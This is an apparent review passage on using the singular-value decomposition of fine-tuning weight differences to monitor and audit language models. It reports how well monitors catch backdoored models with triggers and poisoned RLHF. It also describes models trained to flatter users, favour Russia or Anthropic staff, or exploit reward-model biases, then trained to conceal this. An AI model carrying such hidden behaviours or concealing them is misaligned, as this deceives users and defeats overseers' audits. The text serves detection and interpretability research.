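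### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 conversations and another of the same kind arrives. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with probability 1/n. Adding this up over t directions gives

P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n

With 1,280 directions the bound is 2,560/n, so lowering it to 1% takes 256,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their backdoored models on about 45,000 (nine tenths of a set of 50,000), for which this formula gives 5.7%. The bound for the monitor they ran is about 10%, because using separate ranges for user and model tokens doubles the number of ways to raise an alarm, while skipping three layers removes only 120 directions.

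On held-out conversations, the average false-positive rate for each kind of backdoored model was between 0.2% and 0.7%, far below the bound. The bound is loose because it adds up the directions' risks as if no two ever flagged the same text. An unusual text probably falls outside many ranges at once, and the 0.01 tolerance prevents small excesses from being flagged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate fell in proportion to 1/n, as the formula predicts.

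The same argument would hold for 1,280 random directions, since it depends only on new conversations resembling the old ones. Evidence that the directions are meaningful therefore has to come from what they detect, not from a low false-positive rate.

### Backdoors and forgotten topics

The backdoored models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears in the prompt and refuse them otherwise. Five came from a public benchmark and were fine-tuned with LoRA. Zhong and Raghunathan trained others by full fine-tuning. Five more came from a competition whose organisers had poisoned the RLHF stage (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training).

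| Training | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
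| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One secret string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% of triggered completions flagged, which leaves out the 67% in the third row. They blame that figure on two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration chats. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a replacement with rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%.

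The fully fine-tuned backdoors only started working properly around step 250 of training, but at step 100 the monitor already caught every triggered prompt in the models with one trigger word or two words together. This suggests that the monitor responds to the trigger itself, which had already appeared in training, and not to whether the model will comply.

In a case study of one competition model, Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless counterpart to each. A single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth-largest direction from the attention output matrix of layer 4, so anyone who examined only the largest would have missed it. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in activations, also found the split when the data included all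 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only ten.

Individual directions also carried information that the overall size of the change did not. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged a prompt whenever the activation difference at the model's middle layer was unusually long. On one competition model, this caught 12% of the harmful prompts with the trigger and 72% of those without it, while WeightWatch caught all the triggered prompts. Poisoned RLHF had both planted the backdoor and changed how the model refused, and length alone doesn't distinguish the two changes.

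Detection rates varied more across three models whose developers had tried to remove particular knowledge. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about the targeted topic for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to forget harmful content, and only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. False-positive rates were at most 1.8%.

None of this shows that a direction is monosemantic. The alarm goes off if any one of more than a thousand directions leaves its range at any token. A direction that responds to a trigger and ten unrelated topics will still detect the trigger, as long as the trigger pushes it further than the other topics do. Even the mixed directions in the French and medicine example could make good alarms. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes the SVD gives the right directions, and that it can't handle superposition.

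A model trained to forget a single subject, Harry Potter, suggests that few directions may relate to the purpose of a fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the texts with the highest and lowest cosines for every direction and searched them for keywords. "Harry Potter" appeared in 1.8% of these texts, compared with 0.1% or less for five other models. Someone auditing the model would probably notice this difference, but about 98% of the texts don't mention Harry Potter by name.

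### What the directions meant in ordinary chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to three popular chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran the same million conversations through all three. For each direction, they took the 30 conversations with the highest cosines and picked ten. They cut each of the ten off at the token where its cosine was highest, then had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what the ten had in common. They did the same for the lowest cosines, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

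Some labels are clear and specific. One end of a Llama direction got the label "English step-by-step answers; highlighted token marks next numbered item." Labels mentioning mathematics or formulas made up 5.3% of the total for Llama, 2.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for OLMo. Emoji appeared in 26 labels for Qwen and in one or two for each of the other models. Five labels for Qwen, three for OLMo and one for Llama were about prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers were surprised to find these labels for all three models and took them as a sign that all three developers had trained on such prompts. Another possible explanation is that the million test conversations, which were the same for all three models, contain many of these prompts.

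They don't report what share of all directions was interpretable, and they didn't label any neurons for comparison. Their keyword counts allow only a rough guess. The main list has ten fairly specific subjects, including refusals, jailbreaks, translation, poems and marketing. Ignoring any overlap, their counts add up to about 8% of the total for OLMo, 18% for Llama and 22% for Qwen. Some directions with clear meanings will be about other subjects, but a keyword doesn't guarantee a clear meaning. Qwen's mathematics count includes a direction labelled "Model answering math, songs, movies; truncation at formatting tokens", and one of its six political labels describes conversations about programming, algorithms and a single political incident.

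The most common descriptions are not very informative. Between 47% and 67% of labels contain the word "multilingual". About two in five contain a word beginning with "end" or "conclusion", and many others mention that the text was cut off. The researchers had cut it off, so GPT-5.1 was partly describing their procedure. The two ends of a direction can also differ a lot. GPT-5.1 labeled the other end of the Llama direction for numbered steps as multilingual questions and answers that stop after a quotation or mid-word.

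Zhong and Raghunathan note that many directions seem to have a mix of functions. In one example from Llama, the ten texts at one end of the direction included two about Chinese political ideology, five involving programming, two about Japanese and one question about the First World War. The most extreme text was one of the political ones, so a reader who saw only that text would have called it a politics direction. GPT-5.1, limited to a ten-word label, ignored the subjects and described how the texts were cut off. They think short labels reduce noise because only a pattern shared by all ten texts is likely to appear in the label. But a mixed direction then gets a vague label instead of being explicitly identified as polysemantic.

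They checked some of the findings against behaviour. On 30 competition mathematics problems, with no request to work step by step, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. This fits the label counts, since OLMo had the fewest labels about steps. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, which fits its 26 emoji labels. OLMo used one in 26% and Llama in 6%, although OLMo had one emoji label and Llama had two. Both tests compare chat models with one another, whereas testing what fine-tuning changed would require comparing each model with its own base.

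OLMo's training data is public, which allowed a more direct check. The researchers sampled 3,000 examples from each of two fine-tuning stages, one using example answers and one using preferences between answers, and had a language model sort them by subject.

| Subject | Share of example answers | Share of preference data | OLMo directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
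| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
| Midjourney | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Poems | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |

The match is only approximate. Refusals have slightly more directions than mathematics despite being far rarer in the data, while marketing and politics have almost none. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data doesn't always change behaviour, noting that OLMo remained bad at mathematics and solved only 8.5% of GSM8K problems. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the check weak, because no result could count against the labels if a mismatch is taken to mean that the data had no effect. The Midjourney match also rests on three or four examples in each sample.

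### Reading the directions as words

Labelling a direction from conversations only works if the relevant behaviour occurs in them, so it only reveals a backdoor if someone happened to use the trigger. Translating the directions into the model's vocabulary would avoid this problem, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that WeightWatch doesn't do this.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one of which brought up whales whenever a secret string appeared. They kept the top four write directions from each matrix and ranked about 72,600 words and word fragments by how strongly each direction promotes them. The simplest way to translate a direction into words, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to it as if the later layers left it unchanged.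 For the whale model, this put a whale word 28th in the list combined over layers, and the first ten entries were fragments such as "for", "s" and "wh". A better method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates what the later layers of the base model do to it. This moved "whale" to first place, followed by "the", "for" and "s". With this method, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten for 11 of the 12 models.

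This is good evidence that large singular directions contain information about what a backdoor does, but weaker evidence that any one direction is clear. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each word by its best position in any of 16 lists per layer (eight directions, each with both signs) and then combined the results across 24 layers. They also knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick out "whale" from a list that is otherwise filler. They present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

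Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that Zhong and Raghunathan did not use. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Whale words did not rank high in the controls for the whale backdoors, which supports the main result. But in the LoRA version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. They also tried to find triggers, using the read directions of matrices that take the residual stream as input. The trigger often ranked first or second, but it ranked as high in the control. Those directions show what the model learned to detect in its training prompts, whether or not it learned to respond differently to it. The same could be true of the WeightWatch alarms that went off before the backdoors worked.

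The top directions revealed less in a smaller model. Bulut (2026), *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M so that, when a trigger is present, it writes code that sends web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". In three of the models used to develop the method, the top 16 directions accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical MLP output matrix. The top directions showed both the old ending and the new one in 10 of 17 backdoored models.

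Bulut therefore added a second table, computed from the entire change to the last MLP. Given both tables, a language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. Because the model saw both tables, these results can't be attributed to the singular directions alone. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which is surprising because an adapter's weight difference has few singular directions and should be easier to interpret.

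The first table also covered the 32 neurons in each layer whose output weights had changed most. In one example that Bulut shows, the word "invalid" stood out in the changes to individual neurons as well as in the singular directions, so a readable word is not by itself a reason to prefer singular directions to neurons. There is no count of whether neurons or singular directions showed the backdoor more often.

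### Singular directions of ordinary weights

Zhong and Raghunathan also took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights themselves, without subtracting the base weights. On the five competition models, with the false-positive rate set to about 10%, this caught every triggered completion for two models, 43% and 45% for two others, and 7% for the last, which is no better than chance. Subtracting the base weights had given nearly perfect detection on all five, so the subtraction matters, though the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights are sometimes informative on their own.

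The 2022 study that translated GPT-2's singular vectors into words describes those directions most fully. It examined 960 directions in the MLP input matrices of GPT-2 medium by hand and found that the first direction in a matrix was usually one of the least interesting, translating to a list of very common or very rare words. The study then used GPT-3 to label the top 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to reject invented themes. The share GPT-3 labeled interpretable rose from roughly 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. However, GPT-3 tended to find themes where there were none, and the second prompt only partly corrected this.

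They also tested whether a direction had the effect its words suggested. Removing a direction associated with fire from one attention head made the model less likely to say "fire" where the text called for it, and the drop was larger than when they removed the head's other directions. Removing one associated with ice made "fire" more likely. But removing a single direction rarely changed what the model wrote, apparently because many layers do similar work.

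Later studies also find meaningful structure, but not always one function per direction. *Beyond Components* (2025) looked inside attention heads that researchers had treated as single units, such as the "name mover" heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence. It found several overlapping functions within a head, aligned with different singular directions, though some directions remained hard to interpret. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into rank-one components, each with a read direction (the "detector") and a write direction (the "effector"). It presents this as a much faster alternative to training a tool such as an SAE, and one that is faithful to the original weights. The speed is a practical advantage, but every full SVD is faithful in this sense.

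Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) comment most directly on how singular directions compare with neurons. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, they studied image networks with layers that slide small filters across an image. They flattened each filter into one row of a matrix, took the SVD of that matrix and looked for images that strongly activated each singular direction. In VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, one direction responded to features shared by two pictures of dogs. They argue that singular directions preserve information about what a layer amplifies and suppresses, and that much of this information can be lost when researchers look at one output channel at a time.

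Davis Brown, a co-author, later commented under the GPT-2 study that the directions in their image networks were "at times more interpretable than neurons". He called this a qualitative impression, and the paper doesn't measure the comparison. He also said that the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the rest, as in GPT-2. In VGG-16 it often responded to something like fur or hair, which is common to many image classes.

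Praggastis and colleagues, however, cite earlier work on image networks which found that directions close to the neuron axes were more meaningful than random rotations of them. They think this is partly because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. Singular directions are not random rotations, so the finding doesn't settle whether they are more meaningful than neurons, but it shows that neurons are a stronger baseline than an arbitrary set of directions.

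## Keeping only the largest components

WeightWatch uses the top 20 directions of each matrix, but its detection rates don't measure how much of the fine-tuning those directions account for. If a few components account for nearly all of it, researchers can discard the rest and have far fewer parts to interpret. Whether they can do this depends on how much of ΔW's size is in the top components and how much of the new behaviour remains after the others are removed, and these two shares can differ.

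### Stable rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. It isn't very informative about a fully fine-tuned model, because a singular value of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) subtracted the base weights from the instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, and found that nearly every difference had full rank or came very close to it.

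Stable rank takes size into account:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁²

Here ‖ΔW‖²_F, the squared norm, is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 2, the stable rank is (100 + 9 + 4)/100 = 1.13, while the ordinary rank is 3. The first component's share of the squared norm is one divided by the stable rank, in this case 88%.

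Many small components can together hold more of a matrix's squared norm than a large first component. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1, its stable rank is about 11, and the first component holds only 9% of the squared norm.

### How concentrated real differences are

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated the median stable rank over each model's matrices for 13 pairs of models, covering several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates fixed answers. Ordinary distillation works the same way, but the answers come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. In on-policy distillation, it also writes its own answers, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

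| Training | Pairs | Median stable rank | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 83 | 1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 28–46 | 2–4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 12–17 | 6–8% |
| On-policy distillation | 7 | 7–20 | 5–14% |

In one of the supervised fine-tunes, the top 16 components together held about 15% of the squared norm, similar to the 15–19% for MLP output matrices in Bulut's small fine-tuned models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports an even flatter spectrum for a model trained further on code, where capturing 90% of the difference took roughly half of the 4,096 components. But adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum, so a long tail doesn't necessarily mean the model learned thousands of separate things.

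LoRA adapters can be far more concentrated. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports stable ranks between 1 and 2 for most matrices in adapters with a maximum rank of 64 or more. The first component of each of these matrices therefore holds at least half of the squared norm. This concentration may depend partly on the training algorithm. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the stable ranks of the LoRA matrices A and B were about 3–5 with the Adam optimiser and 6–7 with the Muon optimiser, although these figures are for A and B separately, not their product.

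In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same tasks. They took the SVD of the whole fine-tuned matrix, not of ΔW, and looked for singular vectors unlike any in the base matrix. LoRA added such vectors, called "intruder dimensions", among those with the ten largest singular values. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA on mathematics data when its rank was as high as 2,048. When they scaled down the intruder dimensions, the models recovered much of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little on the new task. A large new direction can therefore cause much of the side effects of fine-tuning while contributing less to the improvement on the new task.

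Full fine-tuning may instead adjust the matrix's existing components. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, studied instruction tuning and distillation of long reasoning. To a good approximation, training multiplied a matrix's main singular values by a single factor and applied the same rotation to its read and write directions. The scaling mattered little, but performance collapsed when they made the two rotations differ.

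Both changes would look spread out in ΔW. If every singular value grows by 5%, ΔW is 0.05 times the base matrix and no more concentrated than it. A matched rotation is worse for truncation. Suppose a base matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, and training turns its left and right singular vectors by the same 10°. Then ΔW has two singular values of about 0.35. These are equal at any angle, so the SVD has no unique first component, and keeping only one component doesn't give a smaller rotation.

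*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Full fine-tuning mostly increases the top singular values, turns the corresponding singular vectors towards the task and leaves the rest unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with near-uniform scaling, and the pattern may depend on the model and the training.

### Whether the behaviour survives

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They kept only the first component of each matrix's ΔW, enlarged it to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components.

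*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first component holds so little of the update's squared norm that it would have almost no effect unless enlarged. It must be multiplied by the square root of the stable rank, so a stable rank of 16 means making it four times as strong. The component's direction clearly matters for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the original update worked mainly through it.

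Ye and colleagues also measured safety and instruction following. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping only the enlarged first component lowered the safety score from 77.4 to 73.2 and the instruction-following score from 78.2 to 74.6. Most of the other models they tried also got worse. They conclude that the smaller components preserve these abilities, but the damage could also come from making one component several times stronger.

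Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on two fine-tuned versions of one model, keeping only the top 1% of each update's components and enlarging the result. They scored the models on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The base model scored 29.2%. On-policy distillation raised this to 39.4%, and its truncated and enlarged update scored slightly higher, at 41.5%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 38.3%, but the score fell to 1.7% with its truncated and enlarged update. If the top components had been merely irrelevant, the score should have stayed near 29%. The enlargement probably broke the model, since the supervised update was already about 17 times as large as the distillation update.

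*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tested removing the top components, in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. On one benchmark, a model called GR00T scored 62.4 before reinforcement learning and 81.6 with the update to one group of its modules. Keeping only the top four directions of each matrix in the update gave 81.2, and keeping everything except those four gave 65.2. Running both tests gives better evidence than keeping the top directions alone, because it also shows that the other directions recover little of the improvement by themselves.

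### Truncating models with hidden behaviours

The post on auditing uses truncation to expose behaviour that a model has learned to hide. Its test models come from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 LoRA models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. For each behaviour, some models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI with the behaviour, and others from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

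In the post's experiment, every ΔW was cut to rank one, and each truncated model was asked 15 questions inviting it to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged at least one of the guesses to be right. Over nine repeats of the experiment, the success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for those trained on transcripts.

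They give the example of the model that is only positive towards Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it admitted to nothing worse than hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas.

The success rates for document-trained models are high, but they should be compared with those of an investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues had already built. It chats with a model and can use various tools, the best of which makes the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 83–87% of attempts on document-trained models. It didn't need the weights, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than GPT-5. The models being investigated may also differ, since the published rates are for Llama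 3.3 70B and the post plots the spectrum of an adapter for Qwen 3 14B.

A fairer baseline would use the same 15 questions and the same GPT-5 investigator on the full adapters, but the post doesn't include a success rate for this. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later version of the work, reports the same split between document-trained and transcript-trained models. It also introduces a method that performs about as well as truncation but uses only the two models' output scores, not their weights. *LoRAcles*, which trains language models to answer questions about whole adapters, now reports the best results on AuditBench.

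### Does the first component hold the behaviour?

The post suggests that the first component encodes the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones encode its concealment. Truncation would then remove the concealment, and the model would admit to the behaviour. The researchers call this explanation speculative and unverified, and note that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

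The training setup makes it more plausible for document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on the data once in batches of eight, or 5,000 steps for the documents and 750 for the transcripts. The weight change that produces the behaviour is therefore likely to be larger, relative to the change that conceals it, in the document-trained models. As in the French and medicine example, the SVD separates two changes best when one is much stronger. The document-trained adapters have lower stable ranks, but we can't tell from stable rank alone what the first component contains.

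There is a direct way to check. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate adapters and then added them together, so

ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_concealment

Anyone with both adapters could measure how much of the first component of ΔW comes from each. They could also remove only the first component. If the hypothesis is right, this should eliminate the behaviour but leave the concealment. The post reports neither test.

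The gap between the two groups may have little to do with singular components. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%, according to the post. Sheshadri and colleagues give slightly lower figures of about 51% and 9%. Transcripts demonstrate the behaviour without describing it in words as the documents do, so a transcript-trained model may be unable to describe what it does even if the concealment is removed completely.

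This probably explains much of the gap, but the average rates don't account for all of it. If a model had an independent 10.5% chance of confessing in each answer, the chance of at least one confession in 15 answers would be 1 − 0.895¹⁵, or about 81%, and GPT-5 succeeded far less often. One likely reason is that confessions are unevenly distributed, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models don't confess reliably even before concealment training. GPT-5 may also have missed a single confession among 14 unhelpful answers, or truncation may have left some of the concealment in place. Failures were also common for behaviours that appear only in particular situations, such as planting messages in text that the model identifies as training data.

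A simpler explanation for the successes is that truncation weakens the adapter. Cutting a matrix with a stable rank of 1.5 to rank one reduces its norm to 1/√1.5, or 82% of its original value. Multiplying the whole adapter by 0.82 would reduce the norm equally without choosing any component. If concealment is more fragile than the behaviour, this scaling alone might make the model confess. The post reports no such control, so its results don't establish that the successes depend on keeping the first component in particular.

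Cai and colleagues varied the strength of the first component in their reasoning models, and performance peaked at about 0.7 times the full update's size, so a behaviour can survive a substantial reduction in strength. They also tested other large components one at a time, and several improved reasoning, though less than the first did. This is some evidence against each component having a separate function, but it may not apply to the AuditBench models, which learned two opposing things rather than one skill.

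### A model with 52 biases

The same researchers briefly tried truncation on a model with many hidden habits. It was trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. For example, it learned to write variable names in camelCase and to add unnecessary decimal places to numbers, as in "15.0 push-ups". The investigator still made only ten guesses, so ten was the highest possible score.

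| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified | Answers mentioning reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The investigator suggested only at rank three that reward models were behind the odd habits. This adapter's stable ranks are much higher than those in AuditBench, so the researchers consider the failure at rank one consistent with their explanation. They suggest that the biases may be spread over more components.

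This fits how the SVD treats many changes of similar size. If the 52 biases were equally strong and perpendicular in both their read and write directions, the stable rank would be 52 and the first component would hold about 2% of the squared norm. That component could be any mixture of the 52 biases, because they would all be tied in strength. Keeping more components would capture more of the change but wouldn't separate the biases.

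However, the experiment is too small to show that this happened. The researchers describe it as preliminary, tested no rank above three, and give no score for the full adapter. Truncation also weakens an adapter more when its stable rank is high, so the rank-one version may have failed because too little of the update was left to affect the model's answers. Enlarging the first component, as Cai and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

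## Rank-one adapters compared with neurons

Reducing a finished weight update to one component per matrix can damage what the model learned. Ward and colleagues avoided this by allowing only one component per matrix from the start of training. They then graded these components and ordinary neurons with the same procedure, the most direct test so far of whether the components of a weight difference are easier to interpret than neurons.

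### A reasoning model with 448 added directions

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Ward and colleagues wanted to know how small a change could turn an ordinary chat model into one. They added a rank-one LoRA adapter to all seven matrices in each of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's 64 layers, four in the attention block and three in the MLP block. They trained the adapter for five epochs on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, about 10 million tokens. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many weights as the model.

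| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter clearly achieved most of full fine-tuning's improvement on these benchmarks. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on few problems. The AIME scores correspond to 7 correct answers out of 30 for the base model, 15 for the adapter and 18 for full fine-tuning, so "73%" is a gain of eight problems compared with eleven. On GPQA-Diamond, the adapter gained 18 questions and full fine-tuning gained 20.

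A rank-one component computes one number per token from its input, and Ward and colleagues treat that number as the component's activation. The whole adapter has 192 MLP components and 256 attention components, so it produces 448 numbers per token. A neuron also produces one number per token, which the MLP block multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to the residual stream, so the same tools work on both.

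Rank-one components still differ from neurons in where they read and write, and in being linear. In each layer, two of the three MLP components write into the hidden layer. Their write directions have one entry per neuron, so a single reading can shift every neuron in the block. The third component reads from the hidden layer, so its reading is a weighted sum of neuron activations. A neuron's non-linear step pushes many of its activations close to zero, but a component's reading is purely linear, so the component adds at least a little of its write direction on almost every token.

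Ward and colleagues trained this adapter separately rather than extracting it from the fully fine-tuned model. Explaining the adapter would therefore explain one way of making the model reason, but full fine-tuning may have produced a different one.

### About as clear as neurons

Ward and colleagues graded each unit with the GPT-5-mini procedure described earlier, using the 64 passages from the adapter's training set that activated it most. For the baseline, they used the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the unmodified model, 3,840 in total. This should be as good as a random sample, because the order of neurons within an MLP is arbitrary.

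GPT-5-mini rated only 22% of the adapter directions as cleanly monosemantic, the top grade, and neurons scored about the same. Ward and colleagues consider the similarity a positive result because other researchers already do useful work with neurons.

How close a match could the experiment detect? For a share of 22% among 448 units, the standard error is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 448) ≈ 0.020

which gives a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, or 18% to 26%. The neurons add little uncertainty because there are so many more of them. If adapter directions were really a tenth more likely than neurons to be clear, or a tenth less likely, this experiment would probably not have shown it. A twofold difference would have been obvious.

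The uncertainty may be larger, since this calculation treats the 448 units as independent. In each layer, three of the attention components read the same input vector, and two of the MLP components read another. If training gave some of these components similar read directions, the experiment has fewer than 448 independent observations.

Adapter directions and neurons differed more in what they responded to than in how clear they were. Ward and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to derive categories from the explanations and GPT-5-mini to sort the directions and neurons into them. Adapter directions were more likely than neurons to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use while reasoning. One direction responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark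 positions in a molecule's name. Ward and colleagues say they hand-picked these three examples, so the examples illustrate good cases rather than typical ones.

The choice of text could easily have affected the result. The adapter was trained on these 1,000 solutions, so each of its directions probably responds to something in them. The neurons were trained on general text. If a neuron detects recipes, its 64 strongest passages in a collection of mathematics and science problems would only resemble recipes in various ways, and GPT-5-mini would reasonably call it polysemantic. This favours the adapter, so neurons could do better than the adapter on a broader sample even though the two tied on this text.

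Narrow text may also make directions look more interpretable than they are. When most passages are about mathematics, even a meaningless direction could have 64 passages that fit a label like "mathematical symbols". Grading random directions would show how often this happens, but Ward and colleagues didn't include that control, so we don't know how much of the 22% reflects something learned in training.

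The comparison also used only one judge, GPT-5-mini. If it is generally too strict or too generous, that affects both groups and largely cancels out, but a bias toward certain kinds of patterns would not. A word shared by 64 passages is easier to notice than a shared step in an argument, so a method that rewards shared words may undervalue directions for reasoning.

The 22% figure is a poor estimate of how many directions respond mainly to one thing, because the top grade requires all 64 passages to fit the explanation clearly. If each passage independently had a 99% chance of fitting, all 64 would fit only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴), so a strict judge would deny the top grade to almost half of the units that respond to one thing 99% of the time. This matters less when comparing adapter directions with neurons than when comparing either with figures from other studies.

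The evidence comes from one adapter, for one model and one kind of skill. Ward and colleagues point out that a larger training set might have taught the model things their adapter lacks.

### What the components do

Ward and colleagues also set single components and whole layers of the adapter to zero and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP components had larger effects than attention components, and the largest on average came from those on the gate matrix, which helps determine how active each MLP neuron is. They then removed all the components of one type at once.

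| Components removed | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| All attention components | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| All MLP components | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
| Whole adapter (base model) | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |

Without its MLP components, the adapter is close to useless. The paper concludes that MLP components contribute more than attention components. The evidence is convincing on the two mathematics benchmarks, but on the science questions the two ablated models' scores differ by only two questions.

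The science results also show that the attention and MLP components depend on each other. Removing the attention components eliminates 72% of the adapter's gain, and removing the MLP components eliminates 83%. These losses total 155%, so we can't divide the gain between the two groups. Individual components could also depend on each other, and describing them one at a time would then leave out part of what they do together.

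None of this tests whether the descriptions are right. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing that its label explains why. Ward and colleagues also don't report whether the clearly labelled directions had larger or smaller effects than the rest, so the 22% could include many of the important components or very few.

Steering was meant to provide the missing evidence, but the results were inconclusive. It had visible effects only at extreme strengths, possibly because each direction does little without the other 447. Those effects were mostly backtracking, which may be weak evidence of what the directions do, since the model had just learned to stop and reconsider and might do so in response to any large disturbance.

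### Why one direction may need several jobs

The French and medicine example shows how Masiak and colleagues could be right that a single direction is polysemantic "by construction". A rank-two adapter has room for both changes, which are equally strong and have write directions a₁ and a₂ set 60° apart. The closest rank-one matrix reads French and medical text equally, and for either one it writes

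½(a₁ + a₂)

So French text gets half the formality it should, along with half a medical warning. Someone who studied this adapter would find two unrelated triggers and a blended response. Here the polysemanticity is in the trained weights, so no better method of analysis could remove it.

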